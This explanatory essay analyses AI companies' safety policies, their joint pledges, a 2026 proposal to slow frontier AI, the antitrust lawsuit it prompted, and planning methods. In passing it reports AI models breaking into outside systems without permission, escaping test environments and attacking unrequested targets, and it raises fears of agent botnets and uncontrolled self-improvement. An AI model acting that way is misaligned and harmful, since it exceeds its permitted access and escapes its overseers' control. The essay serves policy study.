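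Anthropic's plans include public goals that it says are not hard commitments. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around its filters at least as well as all the outsiders who compete for rewards to do so. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a target of January 2027 and completed it in October. So a company can meet a non-binding goal, but Anthropic assessed its own work, and this goal did not require it to hold back a product.

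An appendix contains the promises that depend on competitors. Two of them would oblige Anthropic to delay.

1. If Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
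2. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safety and will delay until it does.
3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first promise applies when Anthropic is far ahead in the race, and the second when everyone in the race is careful. Neither applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries people most. One such rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise, so each additional close competitor makes that promise less likely to take effect.

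The second promise also doesn't settle which company must act first. If every company adopted the same clause, each could wait for strong evidence about the others without breaking its promise. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect for all its first members on the same day, once enough countries had ratified it. Companies could do something similar, but their policies have no common starting date.

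Both delay promises also depend on what counts as highly capable. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if progress normally multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year, it would have to multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

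In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing overall pace would not meet the second test, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress would have slowed to a third of its old pace without those tools, and the tools kept it at the old pace, AI would be tripling the speed of research without meeting the test. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. It concedes that this has proven difficult to define. AI could therefore be doing a large part of the research before the delay promises apply.

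### Clauses that let safeguards fall

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently meaning more protective than the other developer's.

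Google DeepMind's clause was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company argued that some protections have much less social value unless all the relevant developers adopt them. It described these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy took much the same form a year later.

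| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clear lead, or strong evidence that close rivals are careful | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar protections |
| Effect | Anthropic must delay a highly capable model until it is safe enough | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Google may not adopt the protections either |
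| Who decides | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, sometimes with the board and a trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| What the company must disclose | Its reasoning, in risk reports every three to six months | That it is making an adjustment | Nothing specific to the clause |

Anthropic has the most extensive disclosure rules. If it decides that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to press for regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. Anthropic may redact sensitive passages. If the redactions are important and the model is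 highly capable, at least one outside reviewer must see the full text and comment publicly.

But at all three companies, the people who judge whether a rival has been careless, or careful enough, work for the company or serve on its own governance bodies. They also often lack the evidence to make that judgment. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which of its scenarios applies.

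A company can also avoid the question by changing its policy. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. By contrast, a state leaving the 1963 test-ban treaty must give three months' notice.

### An honest admission or a race downwards?

The companies argue that restraint by one developer may achieve little. This argument is fairly strong for cyberattacks, because criminals can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so a careful company that withholds its model may only send them elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a model that its own developer might lose control of, because each developer adds its own danger, as each laboratory does in risky virus research. If five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is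 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, it falls to 7.8 per cent.

Anthropic would answer that this sum leaves out a drawback of stopping, which is that the company that stops may have been the one most likely to discover how to prevent the disaster. This is possible, but every company can say it about itself. And if all five companies go ahead because each adds only a little to the total, the total does not fall.

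Critics of OpenAI's clause had the opposite worry, that a minimum standard isn't a minimum if it moves with competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the main targets of criticism when OpenAI announced it. As written, the clause should not start a spiral, because only the more careful company can use it and must remain more careful afterward. At worst, that company could lower its standards almost to those of the least careful developer.

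That reassurance depends on companies judging themselves accurately. Suppose two companies with this clause both deserve 6 out of 10 for their safeguards, but each rates its rival correctly and itself two points too high. The first believes it is at 8 and its rival at 6, so it relaxes its safeguards to what it believes is 7 but is really 5. The second also believes it is at 8 and now sees its rival at 5, so it relaxes to what it believes is 6 but is really 4. The first can then drop to 3, and each still believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might stop this decline, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. Its duty to announce an adjustment probably helps more, because the rival and everyone else can then dispute the comparison.

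Competition can also raise standards. Dario Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and Anthropic's third promise, to match a rival's better safeguards, is a small written version of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few had done so, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is a chief executive's recollection of his own strategy. It should also work best for practices that rivals can easily copy, unlike a long delay.

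The companies' actions in 2026 don't fit either reading neatly. In August, OpenAI paused certain frontier training after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and said that it required stronger safeguards.

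Anthropic went further in November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause alone. So a company may hold back without a binding promise, at least for a while. But pausing general release does not by itself stop a company from training such models or using them internally, and a company that pauses at its own discretion can resume whenever it chooses.

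Meanwhile, OpenAI was rewriting its framework. If the new version keeps the competitor clause, the clause's wording will matter more than in 2025, because OpenAI now has models at the level where its rules require safeguards even during development. If a rival releases a similar model with weaker protections, that could give OpenAI a reason to relax its safeguards.

### Pledges made together

Companies could avoid much of this by promising the same things at the same time. They have done so voluntarily three times since 2023.

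In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. These covered testing by outsiders, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), labels for AI-generated content and public reports on what models can do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments had no expiry date because the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. They also had no penalties for violations.

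*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. The average score was slightly over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company with excellent security that it never described would score zero for it, and some secrecy about security is sensible, so the low figure does not prove that most companies left their models unprotected. But a competitor deciding whether to keep its own commitments sees little more than those researchers did, so compliance that companies don't describe does almost nothing to build the trust on which an assurance game depends.

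The second pledge, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish frontier safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies, though the one from Elon Musk's xAI was only a draft.

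Twelve out of 20 companies is a poor result for a promise to publish a document, but fewer would probably have published without the deadline, since several did so in the last days before the summit. The promise not to develop was much harder to keep, and each company could set its own thresholds. Anthropic had signed it, and its later refusal to commit unilaterally is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise, if not its wording.

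President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the third pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The two-page text calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

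1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

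The first layer responded to Anthropic's report that its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission in four cases, and to admissions by OpenAI and Meta that some of their models had got outside their test systems. The accord also commits the signatories to regular meetings on safety standards.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Some older promises already have a legal counterpart. OpenAI has published a separate document on how its practices meet a California transparency law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, though it says its own framework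 also goes beyond current legal requirements.

The accord does not require companies to slow down, so a signatory gives up little by complying, and a rival's breach gives the others little reason to leave. The 1963 test-ban treaty was similar, and it lasted partly because it required less. The accord's most useful provision could be its outside auditors, because they might produce the evidence that clauses like Anthropic's need before they can take effect. But the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and a competitor deciding whether to hold back would not see their findings.

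## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and its antitrust waiver

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI. Part of his plan needs rivals to coordinate and may also need an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed an exemption, and four consumers sued Anthropic and three other companies within a week of the essay. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September called for audits but not for a slowdown. By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would bind every frontier developer.

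### From an open letter to proposed legislation

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

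The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, and did not want a pause. One of their main worries was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control them.

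Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. The breach at Hugging Face also alarmed him because OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

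Under Amodei's proposal companies would go on training models, but they would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

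1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** The companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei called some useful forms of this "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.
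3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The antitrust waiver is part of the second step. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

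Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would match the promise on evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. President Trump was less receptive, telling reporters two days after the essay that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. His administration described the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

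Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been cooperating since some weeks before Amodei's essay. The consumers filed their lawsuit three days later.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wanted speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

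### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so American courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that an agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

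When competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did some good. An agreement to develop AI more slowly looks much like a limit on output. But courts generally reserve per se treatment for kinds of agreement they know well from experience, and this kind is unfamiliar, so nobody can be sure which test a judge would apply.

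Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. AI companies that justify a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A common safety test would be easier to defend, because the companies could argue that it helps customers compare products.

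The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Warning one another about attacks and accidents is fairly safe if they leave out prices and business plans. The American law on sharing cyberthreat data explicitly protects some of these warnings, but it is due to lapse on 11 December. Common tests and standards carry more risk, though courts would probably judge them under the rule of reason. Agreeing on how fast to train models or when to release them carries the most risk, and would also slow the race most directly.

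Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate it, even if the company hopes others will follow.

### The lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, the usual award in private antitrust cases. The alleged harm is that a slowdown makes subscriptions to the companies' products less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, and Stan notes that they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

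The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also argue that by requesting a waiver, the companies showed they understood their conduct as coordination, and that by going ahead without one, they showed intent.

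The first of these arguments is weak. A company might ask for a waiver because it does not intend to coordinate until it has permission. Altman's statement is harder for the defence to explain, but it is also ambiguous, since OpenAI could slow down alone, without waiting for permission. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a complaint must state facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals sometimes behave alike without one. Lehane's confirmation that three of the companies were working together helps the plaintiffs. But Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes that work as steps to address safety issues, which need not include a promise to slow down.

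The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases of new advanced models may give them a more concrete loss, but only if they can connect the pause to an agreement. No court seems to have ruled by early December 2026, and a case like this can take years.

Whatever its merits, the suit exposes a legal risk for any voluntary slowdown. Companies can most simply build the confidence that an assurance game requires by saying publicly what they will do and on what condition, but antitrust plaintiffs can present those statements as an offer and an acceptance. The governments that wrote the Montreal Protocol could openly make conditional promises to one another because they were making a treaty, whereas companies that copied its structure would give plaintiffs evidence for another complaint.

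### What companies can do without a waiver

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says frontier AI companies have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. The existing routes differ mainly in who promises not to sue and what the promise covers.

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance from the antitrust agencies | A description of the cooperation that officials consider lawful | Private lawsuits, and a change of policy |
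| Business review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan | Private lawsuits, and a change of policy |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and no triple damages if the companies notify the government | Agreements that restrict the members' other research |
| Waiver passed by Congress | Immunity for whatever the text covers | Everything else, and everything after it expires |

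Guidance has helped with a similar problem before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat data should not raise antitrust concerns. Congress still included an antitrust exemption in the 2015 data-sharing law, so the guidance had evidently not reassured everyone.

A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the department says how it currently intends to respond. This could be enough for a shared safety test, because the companies would learn in advance which details worry officials. But a letter would not have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs, since neither the department nor the FTC can waive a customer's right to sue.

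The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later extended to joint production and standards bodies, does limit private lawsuits. If companies notify the government of a joint venture within 90 days of agreeing to it, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages for conduct that the notice covers. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $12, they would recover $120 million under the act instead of the usual triple damages of $360 million.

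The act would suit a joint laboratory for testing safeguards, but not a slowdown. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects the venture's confidential information and results. A promise by each company to train its own models more slowly is one of the excluded restrictions. The existing routes therefore cover much of the second step in Amodei's plan, but not a joint limit on how fast companies train their models.

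An American waiver would also not apply abroad. Google DeepMind is based in London, and all the large AI companies sell in the European Union, which has its own competition law. Constantin notes that companies have nobody to ask for a comparable waiver in Europe.

### Would a waiver protect the public or the leading companies?

Most antitrust specialists who have commented see no need for a formal exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to experts from across the political spectrum in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to handle safety concerns under current law. Another asked for prompt answers to requests for business review letters, and a third wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

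Some of the experts were cautious because industries have often used safety to justify self-serving agreements. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies, which had presented their cooperation as joint research for the public good, settled. An exemption for safety talks among AI companies could protect a similar agreement, in which each company promises not to be the first to add an expensive safeguard.

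One argument for more protection is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. A company's lawyers may advise against a meeting even if they doubt a plaintiff would win, because years of litigation are expensive. Anthropic had earlier asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current law permits. Supporters of cooperation want the government to create specific channels for it, so that companies don't have to guess what is allowed. One of the Chamber's experts accepted an exemption as a possible answer for explicit coordination, and warned of a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

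These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different activities. Guidance and the existing statutes look sufficient for incident reports and common tests, and an exemption would add new risks for little benefit. Guidance may not be enough for an agreement on speed. One expert told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that weighing lost competition against safety is beyond the agencies' remit, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably rules it out. If so, guidance cannot protect a joint speed limit from private lawsuits. Only Congress can, by exempting the agreement or setting the limit itself. The expert still preferred guidance, because officials can correct it more easily than Congress can correct a law.

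Congress may already have a smaller exemption to consider. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, mentions a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, dated July 2026, that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies sharing information about threats. Such a law would protect companies that warn each other about threats without permitting them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

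Critics of the waiver question the companies' motives as well as their legal reasoning. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. These doubts continued after the move to legislation. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit.

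A slowdown tends to preserve the ranking that exists when it begins, which was also a problem with the nuclear test moratorium. If Anthropic leads and all the companies slow down equally, it keeps its lead while spending less. But a speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would probably help a company two years behind, because it would be free to catch up. That company would suffer if every developer had to pay for audits and evaluators designed for the largest firms. Whether the plan protects incumbents therefore depends mostly on the threshold at which the rules begin to apply, and much less on whether Amodei is sincere.

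The risk of a hidden bargain is easier to reduce than the critics suggest. A waiver could require a government official to attend every meeting, make the companies publish what they agreed, and bar them from discussing prices, customers and hiring. But it could still lapse, as the data-sharing law did, and it would allow the companies to slow down without requiring it. They would still need to trust one another enough to do it.

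### What remains if a condition fails

The three steps of Amodei's plan do not depend on one another equally, and he wrote that they need not happen strictly in order. This gives the plan some protection if any single condition fails.

| | The government refuses a waiver | One company leaves | China does not join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | They continue, since each company can admit them alone | They continue elsewhere, but not at the company that left | They continue in the United States |
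| **Coordination among companies in democracies** | Common tests can survive, but a joint speed limit probably can't | Common tests survive, but a voluntary speed limit may collapse | It can continue while the American lead lasts |
| **Global coordination** | Governments can still negotiate | The United States has less restraint to offer in return | Only limited measures remain, such as a hotline |

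The first step, embedded evaluators, is the most robust because it needs neither a waiver nor a rival's consent. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf responds that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, and listen to them because it can impose severe fines. Without government penalties behind them, Karpf argues, evaluators cannot restrain a company.

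Part of Karpf's argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries from people who have invested in Anthropic, their independence is doubtful. If they earn a fifth as much for work that needs the same skills, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example.

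The objection is strongest where a company has a lot to gain by breaking its word. Suppose that breaking a promise is worth *G* to a company, that evaluators detect the breach with probability *d*, and that detection then costs the company *F*. The promise holds if

d × F > G

Evaluators raise *d*, but even perfect detection does not help if *F* is zero. In practice *F* is above zero even without a new law, because customers and employees may leave, and people harmed by a careless company can sue it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. An evaluator's report could be valuable evidence in such a lawsuit. But these losses are uncertain and may come years later, while the gain from releasing a model early is immediate.

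Evaluators are still useful when *F* is small. If they are allowed to tell outsiders what they find, they reduce the secrecy that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Anthropic dismissed them, the dismissal would at least alert everyone else. Karpf's argument is a good reason not to rely on voluntary evaluators to slow development, but a weaker reason to do without them. Amodei's plan calls on governments to require evaluators, which would partly answer the objection if the law included real penalties.

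The refusal of a waiver did the most damage to the second step, coordination among companies. Companies can still develop common tests, and each can slow down alone, as Altman said OpenAI would. But they can't promise one another a speed limit without serious legal risk. The slowdown therefore depends on each company's guess about what the others will do, so if one company drops out, others could follow.

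Legislation would remove both weaknesses. If Congress set the speed limit, the companies would not need to agree with each other, so they would not need an antitrust exemption, and a company that stopped complying would face penalties. A permanent law would also stay in force if Congress later deadlocked.

Such a law would be hard to pass. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both houses. The November plan therefore replaces several conditions that would have to hold year after year with one that is hard to meet but only has to be met once. That is reasonable for a danger that may last a long time, but it does little for the next 6 to 12 months, the period that worried Amodei in September, because Congress rarely passes a major law that fast.

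Amodei tries to preserve some protection if federal rules turn out weak. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If a federal law overrode state rules and its own rules then went unenforced, people would have less protection than before. Keeping state laws and liability in force prevents that, but it means companies must follow several sets of rules.

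The third step, which concerns China, has made a small start. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes American efforts to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help both governments respond to an accident, but it does not slow AI development in either country. The harder question is whether American companies can accept the risk of slowing down if Chinese companies do not.

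Forethought, a research group, argues that they can, because the United States has a large lead in computing power. A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their old pace, while Chinese companies advance at a fraction *c* of that old American pace. If *c* is larger than *s*, the lead lasts

L / (c − s) months

If American companies have a six-month lead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies move at the Americans' previous pace, the lead disappears after 12 months. By then the slowdown has delayed American models by six months, the same length as the original lead. To gain Amodei's extra year or two this way, American companies would need to start a year or two ahead.

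The result changes if a chip shortage limits Chinese companies to half the old American pace. American companies can then continue at that pace indefinitely and stay six months ahead. A lead in computing power can therefore give them much more time than a lead in finished models, if the lead in computing power lasts and progress depends heavily on it.

This means the plan also depends on the export controls on advanced chips. Amodei wants to keep them in place while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. These aims are in some tension, because China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to slow it down, though it may also have more reason to bargain. The gap could also close in a day if Chinese companies stole a copy of the leading American model, however few chips they had. Slowing down without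 China therefore requires much better protection of model weights than most companies had reported in the past.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, replies to Forethought that reducing the risk to a very low level requires an international deal. The objection holds even if the calculation about the lead is right. Suppose that careless development gives American companies a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese companies an independent 5 per cent chance. The total risk is then 14.5 per cent. If pacing reduces the American share to 2 per cent, the total falls to 6.9 per cent. But American companies cannot bring the total below 5 per cent by changing only their own models.

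These percentages are invented, and the two risks are not independent. American safety research might make Chinese models safer too if it is published, and a stolen American model might make them more dangerous. But the example shows that Forethought and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because Forethought is asking whether the US could slow down alone without losing too much, and the AI Futures Project is asking how much danger would remain. A slowdown without China is worth having if it halves the risk. It would be a mistake to treat it as a substitute for an agreement, or to delay it while seeking one.

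## Methods for finding the assumptions a plan cannot survive losing

Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown would lose different parts if the government refused a waiver, if a company left, or if China stayed out. Planners who simply ask what would remain after each failure can easily overlook a condition or prepare for the wrong one. Military planners and water managers have used more careful procedures. Assumption-Based Planning looks for the assumptions that could make a plan fail if they proved false. Robust Decision Making tests plans against many possible futures, and dynamic adaptive policy pathways show what planners can still do when a policy stops working.

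### Two plans for the same pledge

To compare the methods, suppose five AI companies pledge to limit how fast they train new models. The pledge is lawful only under an antitrust waiver, which Congress must renew four times. If each company complies with probability 0.9 and each renewal passes with probability 0.8, as assumed earlier, all nine conditions hold with probability 0.24, provided they are independent.

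Plan A puts all the companies' effort into the joint limit. Plan B moves part of that effort to safeguards each company can run alone, such as outside testing of its models. Let 100 stand for the protection Plan A gives if everything works.

| | All conditions hold | At least one fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Plan B | 60 | 40 | 45 |

The expected value weights each result by its probability, so for Plan B it is 0.24 × 60 + 0.76 × 40 = 44.8. If *p* is the probability that all the conditions hold, Plan A is better when

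100p > 60p + 40(1 − p)

This is true only if *p* is above 0.5. Plan B scores 40 points lower than Plan A if everything holds and 40 points higher if something fails, so the choice depends on which is more likely. A planner who compares only the results if everything holds, 100 and 60, would choose Plan A and expect to get about half as much protection.

### Assumption-Based Planning

The think tank RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning around 1990 for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. The method starts from a plan that already exists. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

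1. **List the assumptions.** Many are unstated, so planners take each choice in the plan and ask what would have to be true about the world for it to be the right choice.
2. **Mark the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it during the period that the plan covers.
3. **Set signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming weaker or stronger. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake.
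4. **Choose shaping actions.** These usually help to keep an assumption true, though planners sometimes prefer to make one fail.
5. **Choose hedging actions.** These are things to do now in case the assumption fails anyway. To find them, planners imagine a world in which it has already failed and plan again from there.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps using the example of an unreliable car and a dinner date. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

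For the army, the RAND team studied a draft doctrine for future wars and agreed with its writers on a list of 23 assumptions behind it, eight of them unstated. To find out what might overturn these assumptions, the team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had just woken after sleeping for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the army now did. An expert who asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman, for example, evidently thought that this could change.

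The team took four assumptions through the remaining steps. One, unstated in the doctrine, was that American long-range weapons would still be effective. The signposts for it included rivals demonstrating or deploying technology to defeat stealth and precision weapons. The main shaping action was research to keep the weapons effective against such technology.

Dewar writes that finding an unstated assumption about America's lead in these weapons changed the doctrine, which then stressed the importance of keeping that lead. (He dates this to 1987, three years before the documents described in the 1993 report, so he may mean an earlier round of work.) The method therefore changed a real plan, but because the United States kept its lead, nobody can tell whether the change prevented anything.

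Other planners may learn more from the team's published sample of nine assumptions, few of which mattered. Dewar and colleagues concede that only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. People tend to write down the assumptions they have already thought about, and those are often the safer ones.

In the example of the five companies, Plan A fails if any one of the nine stated conditions does not hold. A search for unstated assumptions would add at least two more: that no company outside the pledge catches up, and that the other members would notice if one cheated.

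| Assumption | Signposts | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress renews the waiver | Six months before expiry, no committee has scheduled a vote, or renewal depends on an unrelated budget bill | Ask for a longer term, and show legislators what the waiver has achieved | Identify the joint work that is lawful without a waiver, and run it separately |
| Each company keeps the pledge | A company delays an evaluator's visit or rewrites its promise | Publish regular evidence of compliance | Agree now what the other four will do if one leaves |
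| No outsider catches up | A company outside the pledge is within six months of the leaders | Invite it to join before it catches up | Build safeguards that are worth having even during a race |
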